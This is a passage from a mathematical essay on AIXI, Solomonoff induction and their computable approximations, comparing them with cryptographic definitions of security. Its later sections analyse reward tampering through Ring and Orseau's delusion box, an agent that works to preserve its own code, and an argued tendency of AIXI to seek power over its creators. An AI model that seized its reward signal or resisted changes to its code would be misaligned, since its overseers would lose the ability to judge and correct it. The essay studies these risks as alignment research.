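The relevant measure of the class's size is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "yes if the number is above $c$", one for each $c$, have dimension 1. They can label a single number either way, but given two numbers, they can't label the smaller one yes and the larger one no. The rules "yes if the number lies between $a$ and $b$" have dimension 2. They can label two numbers in all four ways, but given three, they can't label the outer two yes and the middle one no.

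If the items are independent draws from one source, a learner can predict any class of finite VC dimension $d$ with about $d \log T$ mistakes in $T$ rounds. Dependent items can cause far more mistakes. Suppose the threshold $c$ is between 0 and 1, the first item is 0.5, and each later item is the midpoint of the range in which $c$ could still lie. If $c$ is random, the learner has only a 50% chance of predicting each answer correctly, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

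But the process in this example has to contain the threshold $c$. To run correctly for a thousand rounds, it needs $c$ to a thousand binary places, so its program is usually at least about a thousand bits long. If $c$ is 1/3, a short program is enough, but a learner that tries short programs will soon find numbers that get ever closer to 1/3. Voitovych and colleagues generalize this kind of observation to a theorem about every process that some program can simulate within a fixed polynomial time.

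Their algorithm uses one universal simulator for every process and never learns which process it is predicting. The simulator picks a random program, favouring short ones, and runs it within the time limit. If a process $P$ has a program of $K$ bits, the simulator gives every sequence at least about $1/(K^2 2^K)$ times the probability that $P$ gives it. The algorithm works in two phases.

1. It draws about $T$ items from simulated sequences and lists every way in which the class could label them, of which there are at most about $T^d$. For each labelling, it uses a standard learning method to find a rule.
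2. It answers the real questions by drawing a rule at random according to weights, and lowers the weights of the rules that turn out wrong.

For every process within the time limit and every rule in the class, the expected number of mistakes is at most about

$$d \log T + d \cdot K^2\, 2^K,$$

and the running time is polynomial in $T^d$ and in the time limit on the process. Since the second term doesn't grow with $T$, the fraction of wrong answers goes to zero. This is a real guarantee for a single efficient algorithm in a world limited only by its computing time, and the existence of ciphers doesn't threaten it.

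The $2^K$ makes the guarantee very weak for all but the simplest processes. With $d = 1$, the second term is about 100,000 mistakes for a process of 10 bits, $10^{12}$ for 30 bits, and $10^{307}$ for 1,000 bits. Voitovych and colleagues mention another algorithm that makes at most about $d \log T + dK$ mistakes, which is about 1,000 for the 1,000-bit process over a million rounds. Like Solomonoff's bound, this one is proportional to the length of the program, but the algorithm takes time exponential in $T$. Reducing the time to a polynomial replaces $K$ with something like $2^K$ in the bound.

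The algorithm also relies on a subroutine that finds a rule in the class consistent with given examples, if one exists. This is trivial for thresholds, but for a pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key it would mean finding a key that fits the examples. The class of all $2^{128}$ keyed rules has a VC dimension of at most 128, because labelling 129 points in every way takes $2^{129}$ rules, and $T^{128}$ steps would be infeasible even with the subroutine. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the results on pseudorandom functions. Voitovych and colleagues prove that a learner that can only draw complete samples can't avoid some exponential dependence on $d$.

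### Easy to sample, hard to condition

The universal simulator takes little compute to run from the start, since it only has to pick a program and toss some coins. Continuing a sequence that has already begun can be much harder. Suppose we want the simulator to continue the first 2,000 bits of the pad's stream. We could draw samples and discard them until one matched those bits, but the most likely way to get a match is to pick both $G$'s program and the right seed, which happens about once in $2^{1{,}128}$ draws. Any shortcut would be a form of universal extrapolation, and Voitovych and colleagues point out that sampling conditionally from such universal distributions is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions.

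The first algorithm does not need conditional samples because it collects its candidate rules before the first question, but this limits what it can learn. If no rule in the class is always right, the learner can only aim to do nearly as well as the best one. This is impossible with complete samples alone, even for thresholds, because for any learner there is a process and a rule outside the class that make the shortfall grow in proportion to $T$.

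With an efficient way to continue a given sequence, these limits disappear. The shortfall is then at most about

$$\sqrt{dT\,(1 + D)},$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy between the real process and the simulator, a measure of how badly the simulator matches it. The running time is polynomial in both $T$ and $d$, again if one has a subroutine that finds the best rule for a set of examples.

### Worlds in which conditioning is easy

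For some families of processes, taking the past into account requires little computation. One such family is linear systems with noise, like the temperatures of several connected rooms. The state at each step is a fixed matrix $A$ times the previous state, plus random disturbances drawn from a bell curve. The learner does not know $A$. Voitovych and colleagues use a simulator that draws the entries of $A$ from a bell curve and then runs the system. Standard regression formulas update the distribution of $A$ to reflect a given past, and the result is another bell curve, so continuing the sequence is as easy as starting it.

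For $n$ rooms, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule grows roughly like $\sqrt{dT} \cdot \sqrt{n^3 \log T}$. With three rooms, a million rounds, thresholds on one temperature and all other constants set to one, this is about 26,000 extra mistakes, or 2.6% of the rounds. The starting state may affect the system for arbitrarily long, so older methods that wait until the data are almost independent do not work.

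A similar result holds for a standard model of interacting magnets, in which a randomly chosen magnet flips up or down at each step with odds that depend on the others. The learner can answer well in this model even when estimating the interaction strengths would take exponentially more data. But it needs to see which magnet was chosen at each step, an assumption that Voitovych and colleagues find slightly unnatural.

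Restricting the rules can also help. Goldberg and colleagues describe a learner that Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova found in 2016 for circuits of fixed depth that can also count modulo a prime number. It takes somewhat more than polynomial time, and it needs uniformly random examples and the ability to ask for the label of any input, but it relies on no unproved assumption. It works because an earlier proof that these circuits can't compute certain functions contained a test that separates their outputs from random ones. The same kind of test would break a generator, so a weakness that makes a class of circuits useless for ciphers also makes its rules learnable.

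The easy cases suggest that a bounded successor to Solomonoff induction is possible if the world meets two conditions. A single simulator must closely approximate every process in the world, and there must be an efficient way to continue a given past on that simulator. The class of all polynomial-time processes meets the first condition, but it can't meet the second if one-way functions exist. Linear systems and the magnet model meet both, but they leave out tasks a real agent would face, such as reading an email.

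The real world contains ciphers, so a family of hypotheses that describes all of it will include streams that no efficient algorithm can predict. An agent can do well at most other things without predicting those streams, so a bounded successor to AIXI could leave them out and give guarantees only about the rest. Kosoy's partial hypotheses have the right form for this, but there is still no efficient algorithm for using them in worlds as rich as ours.

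## Whether approximations keep the guarantees of the ideal

Many people who work on AIXI would call the search for a bounded successor unnecessary. They think the definition already exists and that machines can approach it as computing power grows, much as Solomonoff expected practical predictors to approximate his uncomputable one. The million-bit pad approximates the one-time pad, with a proven limit on how much secrecy it loses. To show that their view of AIXI is correct, one would need a similar proof that a machine close to the ideal also performs nearly as well.

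### AIXItl and the cost of trying every program

Hutter constructed the first approximation, AIXItl, which he describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. At each step, AIXItl runs every candidate agent program of up to $l$ bits on the history, allowing each at most $t$ steps of computation. Each program prints an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

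Without a filter, AIXItl would select a trivial program that always prints the highest possible estimate of its expected reward. Before it starts, AIXItl therefore goes through all formal proofs up to a certain length and admits a program only if one of them shows that the program's estimate never exceeds the expected reward it would get under the universal mixture.

Suppose three programs pass the filter, with estimates of 4.1, 3.0 and 2.8 and true expected rewards of 4.5, 6.0 and 2.9. AIXItl follows the first, which has the highest estimate and is worth at least 4.1. The second would do better, but its estimate is only 3.0. AIXItl therefore does at least as well as a short proof can show any program within the limits to do. It may do worse than a good program that has no short proof or prints no useful estimate.

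AIXItl needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ operations per step. If $t$ is a million and $l$ is 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that is $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would take about 40 billion years to choose one action, not counting the search for proofs. Yet each program that AIXItl is guaranteed to match needs at most a million operations per step. Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality requires the best program to run on the same machine as the programs it is compared with, so AIXItl does not meet it.

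AIXItl improves as its limits on program length and computation time grow, but each extra bit of program length doubles the computation it needs. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force methods in general need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence.

### Making slow programs unlikely

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed in 2002 to change the weights and leave out the hard time limit. His speed prior, roughly speaking, halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length and also for every doubling of its running time:

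$$\text{weight of } p \;\approx\; \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}.$$

A 990-bit program that takes $2^{40}$ steps has a total of 990 + 40 = 1,030 bits, so it has less weight than a 1,000-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps, which has a total of 1,000 + 20 = 1,020 bits.

Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed a variant of this prior in 2016. The variant predicts well whenever a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. Computing the variant takes up to doubly exponential time, and they proved that it can't be done in polynomial time.

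The program that generates the pad is short and fast, so the speed prior penalises it only slightly. If printing the million bits takes $2^{30}$ steps, the prior's total log loss on the stream is at most about 1,128 + 30 = 1,158 bits. Anyone who could compute this prior efficiently could therefore break the pad.

### Context trees and sampled futures

In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues built a version of AIXI that ran on ordinary computers. Their paper, *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replaces both parts of the formula that are hard to compute.

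An average over context trees replaces the sum over all programs. A context tree specifies how far back a predictor should look. For example, it might use only the last bit if that was a 1, and the last three bits if it was a 0. There are 458,330 different trees of depth up to five. An algorithm called context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, though it updates the counts at only six nodes for each new bit. As with the linear systems of the previous section, taking the past into account takes little computation.

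Random sampling replaces the alternating maxima and sums. The agent simulates many possible futures and takes more samples from the branches that have gone well so far, a technique that Go programs of the time also used.

The games were small and included mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its surroundings. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random. With enough experience, the agent came close to the best possible play in most of the smaller games, and it learned to play Pac-Man, though far from perfectly. Learning each game without knowing the rules at the start was impressive for its day, but the agent still fell far short of the theory's ideal.

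Approximations that consider fewer hypotheses have weaker guarantees. Context tree weighting predicts nearly as well as the best tree, but no tree of fixed depth can learn a sequence such as 01 0011 000111 and so on, because each block is longer than the last and the predictor has to count. AIXItl keeps almost all of AIXI's generality but can't be run in practice, while the agent built by Veness and his colleagues can be run because it gives up nearly all of that generality.

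### Learning the mixture from examples

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) takes a third approach, training neural networks on the output of random programs. This avoids both the search and the hand-picked family.

This works because a network minimises its expected log loss by giving each possible next symbol the probability with which it follows the symbols so far. The three-hypothesis mixture from the section on Solomonoff induction illustrates this. Suppose we draw 3,200 sequences from it. On average, 1,600 come from "all ones" and 800 each from "110 repeats" and the fair coin, so 2,600 begin with 11, and 900 of those continue with a 0. The network therefore does best after 11 if it gives the next 0 a probability of 900/2,600, or 0.346. This is exactly the mixture's prediction in the earlier table, although the network never sees a list of hypotheses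 or applies Bayes' rule. If random programs generate the sequences, the best possible network makes Solomonoff's predictions, subject to whatever limits the researchers put on the programs.

Grau-Moya and colleagues used a programming language with seven instructions. They ran each random program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. Uniformly random programs mostly print uninteresting strings, so they drew programs from a distribution that yields 137 times as many interesting strings. They proved that this preserves universality, provided the distribution gives every finite program some probability, because the result equals Solomonoff's prior for a different universal machine. They then trained each network on 64 million sequences.

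Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. All the networks beat a baseline calculated from the program that generated each sequence, but this doesn't show how close they came to the ideal predictor, because the baseline is a loose upper limit on that predictor's loss. Networks trained on random programs also did slightly better on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, without being trained on them.

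The best evidence that approximations come close to the ideal comes from sources whose exact mixture can be computed. When Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences from random context trees, the predictions of the large Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) almost exactly matched those of context tree weighting. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), reviews a similar experiment with a coin whose bias changes at unknown moments. Over 256 tosses, the networks' total loss differed from that of the exact method by about 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits.

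But when Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 steps, four times the training length, the Transformers failed badly. LSTMs, an older design, got gradually worse, and context tree weighting handles any length. According to the 2026 review, the cause may be the way Transformers encode positions, since they had never been trained on positions beyond 256. The review accepts more generally that the Bayesian theory guarantees nothing outside the training distribution, where the network's design determines what happens. Grau-Moya and colleagues also write that they can't guarantee their networks have Solomonoff's universality.

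### Language models and AIXI's recipe

The 2026 review argues that training language models on internet text is much the same procedure as training on the output of random programs, but with better data. People wrote the text, so it contains the patterns people care about, which the output of random programs seldom does. The review describes these models as among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff induction so far.

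Compression provides part of the evidence, because a predictor that assigns probability $q$ to a file can encode it in about $-\log_2 q$ bits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained only on text, compressed small images to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and audio to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model. With its 70 billion parameters included, Chinchilla does worse than the ordinary formats on the gigabyte of data in the test. Its transfer from text to sound still suggests that it has learned some very general patterns.

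*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low prediction loss does not establish that a model weights hypotheses by $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs. A compressor can favour statistically simple strings without approximating Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, but they contain no repetition that a standard file compressor could exploit. The objection seems right about what compression results can prove, but it doesn't show that language models have some other prior. Compression scores alone probably can't settle which prior they have.

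The review itself mentions evidence against the Bayesian reading. Falck and colleagues tested language models for a property that every Bayesian predictor has on data whose order doesn't matter, and found systematic violations. The reply is that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network, so the violations measure how far real networks are from perfectly trained.

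AIXI also needs planning. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe the recipe as an increasingly universal predictor with explicit search and decision-making added. They call it an open question how far the tools that developers now build around language models meet this ideal, or whether training on rewards teaches the models to plan implicitly. They list learning after deployment, very long contexts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of today's models, and say their own arguments for pushing the current approach to superintelligence are neither complete nor conclusive. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which can't immediately be turned into a design for a modern engine.

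AIXI Labs bases its research on a similar resemblance between trained agents and AIXI. Even if this resemblance holds, a predictor close to the ideal one may have much weaker guarantees.

### A gap of one hundredth of a bit

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what an approximate predictor keeps. Let $\xi$ be the ideal mixture and $\rho$ the predictor that training produced. The gap is

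$$\eta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right],$$

the total number of extra bits that $\rho$ loses, on average, over sequences drawn from the mixture. Training reduces this quantity. In any one environment $\mu$, however, the extra loss is the average of the same logarithm over the sequences that $\mu$ produces, and this can be far larger.

They measure error as the total squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over both possible next bits, so it is twice the sum used earlier in Solomonoff's bound. On average over environments drawn according to the mixture's weights, $\rho$ has at most $\eta \ln 2$ more error than $\xi$. For a gap of $\eta = 0.01$, the extra error is at most about 0.007 over the whole sequence, which is negligible.

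For a single environment with weight $w$, Li and Teng prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The constant in front is about 1.1. The first term is the kind that Solomonoff's bound contains, and the second is the price of approximation. With the universal prior, $w$ is about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the environment's complexity. An environment of 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The first term is then 20, and the second is

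$$0.01 \times 2^{20} \approx 10{,}486.$$

Up to constants, the guaranteed bound in this environment is about 10,500, while the average loss is below 0.01. Shrinking the gap helps very little, because 3.3 more bits of complexity are enough to offset a tenfold reduction.

Li and Teng show that some predictor reaches the bound up to a constant factor. Their construction starts from an environment that always prints the same sequence. Suppose the sequence's first few bits form a string $y$ with probability $2^{-20}$ under the mixture. After seeing $y$, the ideal predictor soon predicts the rest well. We change its predictions only for the 10,485 steps after $y$ on this sequence, where it now gives each bit a probability of one half.

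In training, sequences that start with $y$ turn up about once in a million. Each of the changed predictions costs at most one bit, so the average cost is at most

$$10{,}485 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.01,$$

which is within the allowed gap. In the environment that really prints this sequence, the predictor meets $y$ every time and then guesses blindly 10,485 times. Every guess adds 1/2 to the squared error, so the extra error is about 5,200.

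The construction needs a string whose probability is not much higher than the weight of its environment, but many strings also begin simpler sequences, which raises their probability. Li and Teng solve this with strings that encode their own length. Each consists of $m$ ones, a zero, and $m$ further bits, such as 1110101 for $m = 3$. No such string is the beginning of another, so their probabilities add up to at most one, and a standard theorem relates each string's probability to its complexity. As a result, for any gap above zero, there are infinitely many environments in which some predictor fails on this scale.

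A single predictor can't fail like this in every environment. The weighted average of its extra error can be at most 0.007, and an extra error of 5,200 in an environment with a weight of one in a million accounts for nearly three quarters of that. But hundreds of thousands of environments may have about that weight, and we can't tell from the training loss which one the predictor fails in.

The paper is new, and Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised. The construction above is short enough to check by hand, so the main conclusion doesn't depend much on trusting the longer arguments.

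### Giving rare worlds more weight

Li and Teng also ask what happens when the environments one cares about differ from those in training. If no environment is more than $C$ times as likely in use as in training, the extra error, compared with an ideal predictor for the new mix, is at most

$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\Big)^2.$$

If a family of tasks makes up a millionth of the training mixture and the gap is again 0.01, then $C$ is about a million and the bound is about 7,900. If the developers add such tasks until they make up a tenth of the training data, and train to the same gap, the bound falls to about 3.2. For the original tasks it is still only 0.17. Li and Teng see this as a reason to use synthetic data and to mix old data into later training. But this requires knowing beforehand which rare tasks will matter.

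The same formula covers a change of universal machine. For exact Solomonoff induction, changing the machine adds a constant to the total loss. For an approximate predictor, Li and Teng's bound contains a term of $4^c\eta$, where $c$ is the largest change, in bits, that the new machine makes to any environment's complexity. With $c = 50$ and a gap of $\eta = 0.01$, this term is about $10^{28}$, so the guarantee is useless in practice. Choosing a better distribution of programs, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did, amounts to choosing a different machine, so the choice of machine can matter a great deal for learned predictors.

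A limited number of training sequences adds a third source of error, after the limits of the network and imperfect optimisation. Li and Teng prove that this error shrinks exponentially with the number of sequences, but the rate in their proof depends on the square of the probability of the least likely possible sequence. For sequences of only 20 bits, that square can't exceed $2^{-40}$ if all strings are possible, so their bound starts to shrink only after more than 500 billion examples. A different proof might give a much better bound. Handling sequences longer than those in training, where the Transformers failed, remains an open problem.

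Two changes to training could reduce the worst errors. If each training sequence is labelled with its type of task, developers can minimise the largest gap over all types, which limits the gap for every labelled type. They could also penalise a power of the total log loss, such as its square. A predictor that loses 10,485 bits once in about a million sequences adds only 0.01 to the ordinary average but about 105 to the average of the squares, so training puts much more weight on correcting it. In the resulting bound, the term for approximation is the square root of $\eta/w$, where $\eta$ now measures the gap in squared loss, which is harder to make small.

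### Approximations that never agree

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that Solomonoff's defenders can't combine two of their answers to complaints about the universal prior. Their standard answer to the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of machine is that the choice stops mattering with enough data. Their answer to the complaint that nobody can compute the prior is that computable approximations exist.

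Universal priors based on different programming languages may give different predictions for what follows ten zeros. In an ordinary language, the shortest program for endless zeros is shorter than the one for ten zeros followed by endless ones, but in a contrived language it could be longer. Each language has an interpreter for the other, though, so each prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The two priors therefore give probability zero to the same events. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, for almost all sequences, after enough data both priors will assign nearly the same probabilities to everything in the future.

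Computable approximations lose this property. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two predictors may exclude different sequences. Suppose one predictor puts half its weight on "all zeros" and half on a fair coin, while the other puts all its weight on the coin. After ten zeros, the first gives the next zero a probability of 0.9995 and the second still gives it 0.5. If the zeros continue, the first predictor's probability that they will never stop approaches 1 while the second's stays at 0, so more evidence drives them towards complete disagreement. The first predictor initially gave this outcome a probability of one half. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that a predictor must give such polarisation a positive probability if the other predictor rules out something to which it gives positive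 probability.

One response is to accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. Neth answers that this requires assumptions about the world beyond computability, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary. Another response is that one's real beliefs follow the uncomputable prior and the approximation is only a calculating tool. Neth grants that this would work if an agent could have uncomputable beliefs, but doubts that a physical agent can.

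The dilemma is serious for anyone who wants the universal prior to be objective. It matters less to an engineer, because the predictions of two approximations that both give weight to the true source will still converge. Neth also notes that the argument is not a problem for Bayesians who accept a subjective choice of prior.

Putnam's argument does, however, limit what Li and Teng's theorem can cover. Any computable predictor has infinite total error on the computable sequence that Putnam constructs against it. If the predictor's gap to Solomonoff's universal mixture were finite over an endless sequence, its total error on every computable sequence would be finite. So no computable predictor has a finite gap to the mixture over an unlimited future. A gap of 0.01 makes sense for sequences of a fixed length, or for a mixture over a restricted class such as programs with a time limit.

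### Why the pad loses so little

The million-bit pad is a very poor approximation by Li and Teng's measure, relative entropy. Its stream has at most 128 bits of randomness, while the one-time pad's stream has a million, so the relative entropy between them is at least 999,872 bits. In the other direction, the relative entropy is infinite because the generator never produces most strings. Yet if the assumption about the generator holds, no efficient attacker has an advantage above $2^{-40}$. A learned predictor, by contrast, can be within 0.01 bits of its ideal and still fail completely in some environment.

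The pad's designers measure closeness to the ideal by what an efficient test can detect, so the reduction covers every pair of messages, even the worst pair for the user. No similar argument works for the learned predictor, because its average loss can be small even if it fails in one rare environment, as the construction with the string $y$ shows.

Ciphers can have rare failures as well. Suppose one seed in $2^{40}$ makes the generator output only zeros, so the ciphertext is the message. This adds about $2^{-41}$ to an attacker's advantage, which is within the allowed failure probability, because the user picks the seed at random and the attacker can't influence the choice. The world in which a predictor has to work isn't picked at random. If the predictor handles that world badly, its good average over other worlds doesn't help.

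The problem may be worse for an agent, because its actions affect which histories it encounters. It could move from situations common in training to very rare ones, perhaps because it wrongly expects a high reward there. Li and Teng's bounds cover only prediction, so how much such an agent would lose is unknown. Wyeth hopes for guarantees that survive constant factors, but these wouldn't cover the factor of $2^K$, which doubles with each additional bit of the environment's complexity.

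## Whether AIXI defines anything like security

If the obstacles to approximation were removed and someone built a machine that collected nearly as much reward as AIXI in every environment, its owner would know that it is very good at getting rewards. The owner of a one-time pad knows what an eavesdropper can't find out, which is a different kind of knowledge. AIXI is a counterpart of perfect secrecy only if it also rules something out. The six requirements for a cryptographic definition can be used to check this, and they apply to AIXI twice because it could be either the cipher or the attacker.

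### AIXI in both roles

| Requirement | AIXI as the system to make safe | AIXI as the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected property | None; the formula maximises expected reward | None; whoever builds the defence has to supply one |
| Attacker's access | Unspecified; any computable environment may be hostile | Whatever reaches AIXI as percepts |
| Compute bound | None | None |
| Tolerated failure | Zero, or a margin $\varepsilon$ of expected reward | Whatever the defence allows |
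| Hardness assumption | None | None would help against unlimited computation |
| Reduction | None | None; the defence needs a direct proof, as the one-time pad has |

The first column describes a capability. It specifies how well the agent must perform without prohibiting any behavior.

Suppose AIXI intercepts telegrams from a weather ship and earns a point for each correct guess about whether the message reports a gale. If the ship uses a one-time pad and 70% of its messages report gales, AIXI can do no better than guess "gale" every time. If the ship uses a million-bit pad generated from a seed, AIXI can work out the method from past telegrams, try every seed and read the message. AIXI therefore separates the two ciphers just as Shannon's definition does.

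Even here the match is imperfect, because Shannon's condition must hold for every prior and each AIXI has only one. A defence that withstands one AIXI might fail against another whose prior suits the problem better, and the difference between the two agents can be enormous.

### Seizing the reward signal

Reward is the obvious candidate for the property to protect in AIXI, since a designer could give it only for good behaviour, but a high reward is no proof of good behaviour if the agent can tamper with the signal. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) shows this problem with a "delusion box", a device that lets an AIXI-like agent rewrite its observations and rewards before they arrive. The box stands for any shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

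The calculation is short. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Setting the box to show a reward of 1 forever is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

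$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work switches once it is two-thirds sure of the box, while one that expects 0.9 switches only when it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent that pursues a goal it recognises from its observations uses the box to produce those observations. An agent that scores a point for each correct prediction sets the box to show something predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, since it learns nothing from observations it produced itself. It is immune to this shortcut, but it is interested in every part of its surroundings, so it isn't obviously harmless to the people living there.

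They then let the environment read and change the agent's program. In a simplified case, the program is either the original or a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to zero. The original sets the box to 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is still in place. The best policy for collecting reward is then the same as the best policy for an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, and whatever the designer wanted the reward to encourage has no effect on it.

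Ring and Orseau call these results statements, support them with arguments, and reserve the word "theorem" for firmer results. Their argument about survival covers an agent that already knows its environment, and they consider it reasonable to expect the same of one that learns. They also assume, in their argument about the box, that the agent has explored enough to be fairly sure the box exists. The arguments are convincing for agents that maximise reward by definition, but they don't show that training on rewards produces agents that maximise reward, which is the point in dispute over AIXI Labs' plan.

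The two-message test for a cipher would be worthless as a definition of security if the attacker could alter the coin flip that selects the message or the record of its result. AIXI's reward reaches the agent through the world it acts on, so the agent may be able to alter it. A definition of alignment needs a way of judging the agent that the agent can't alter, at least in the formal model.

### Priors that make AIXI fail

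AIXI might still serve as a standard of competence, if not of safety. Its definition should then at least separate competent agents from incompetent ones, as Shannon's separates the one-time pad from a pad that uses one bit twice. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that AIXI's definition does this only relative to a choice of universal machine.

Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" comes from a machine that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a string $s$. The machine XORs the agent's actions with $s$ before passing them to the rest of the program, which acts as the hypothetical world. The programs' weights make $s$ uniformly random, so this is a one-time pad applied to the agent's actions, although Leike and Hutter don't describe it that way. With two steps and two possible actions, the hypothetical world receives each of the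 four action pairs with probability 1/4, whatever the agent does. If the agent cares about only the first $m$ steps, all its policies have the same expected reward, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

That machine is plainly contrived, since it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and the designer has to build it for a particular horizon. Their "dogmatic prior" is harder to dismiss. The construction works for any computable policy, such as always pressing the left of two buttons. It adds a hypothesis to an ordinary universal mixture. The hypothesis behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent presses left, but gives no reward ever again once the agent presses right. It starts with about 99% of the total weight, and the ordinary mixture starts with 1%.

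Suppose that, in the real world, the left button gives a reward of 0.02 per step and the right one gives 1. AIXI with this prior expects at most about 0.0099 per step from pressing right, because only the part of the prior with 1% of the weight predicts any reward there. It therefore presses left forever. Experience can't correct the mistake, because as long as AIXI presses left, the two parts of the prior make identical predictions and keep their weights.

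The change of prior that does this damage is small. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine needs an interpreter of only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to run programs for the ordinary one, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward below which the agent abandons its dogma. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is seven bits. The change would add fewer than eight bits to a predictor's total log loss, while the agent above loses 98% of its reward.

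For every computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI collect almost the same reward as that policy in every environment. The Legg-Hutter measure also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure built on another, and some measures give a score close to the maximum to an agent that does nothing. Leike later added the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl from taking any action.

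Pareto optimality is defined without a prior, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI meets this definition, and Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy does. For example, suppose an agent always presses left and a rival starts by pressing right. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to anyone who presses left at the first step and 0 forever to anyone who doesn't. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well everywhere. The same construction works for any policy and any rival that would beat it somewhere.

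Whether a cipher has perfect secrecy does not depend on the attacker's prior or the programming language. Computational secrecy does require the user to choose what counts as a step and whether $2^{80}$ steps is a large enough bound. But reasonable changes to the model of computation alter those numbers by modest factors, whereas the best agent under one universal machine can be nearly the worst under another that differs by seven bits.

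One defense of AIXI is to look for a natural universal machine that excludes dogmatic priors. Markus Müller tried to find one by asking how readily each machine simulates the others, but the probabilities he hoped to obtain don't exist. Requiring the universal machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine still leaves the choice of reference machine open.

The other reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's agent *BayesExp* does this, and its average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling for the same purpose. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. An agent can meet it by walking into a trap, like the robot crushed while exploring, and *BayesExp* has to take actions that it already rates as very likely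 to lose reward or be dangerous. This makes the standard an awkward measure of competence and nearly the opposite of what one wants from a safety property.

### Utilities in place of rewards

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function on the agent's whole history of actions and percepts. Continuity means roughly that events in the very distant future have little effect on utility. They say they are motivated partly by safety, because AIXI's pursuit of reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, however the rewards were administered. They prove that an optimal policy exists for every such utility function.

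The change raises a question that AIXI's formula had hidden. Some hypotheses in the universal mixture eventually stop producing output, and one can read the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies or as ignorance about what comes next. One of the paper's examples has two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that no further percepts arrive. With later rewards discounted by half at each step, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. If we instead rescale the probabilities to remove the chance of an ending, action 2 is worth 2 and the agent chooses it.

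Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They develop the other reading, in which the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability and values a policy cautiously. This reading resembles Kosoy's partial hypotheses, and it gives AIXI's usual value when the utility is a sum of non-negative rewards. Its values are also slightly easier to compute.

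For alignment, the result allows a utility function to express a protected property, but someone still has to write that function. Replacing rewards with utilities doesn't by itself solve the delusion box problem, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent had a utility function and still used the box. That function depended only on observations, however, while Wyeth and Hutter's may also depend on actions, so in principle it could penalise tampering. The designer would then need to know which action sequences count as tampering in every world the agent might be in.

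### An agent in a locked room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a result about agents that have no reason to seek power in the outside world, a narrower requirement than sharing their owner's aims. They call an agent unambitious if no change to the outside world helps it get reward.

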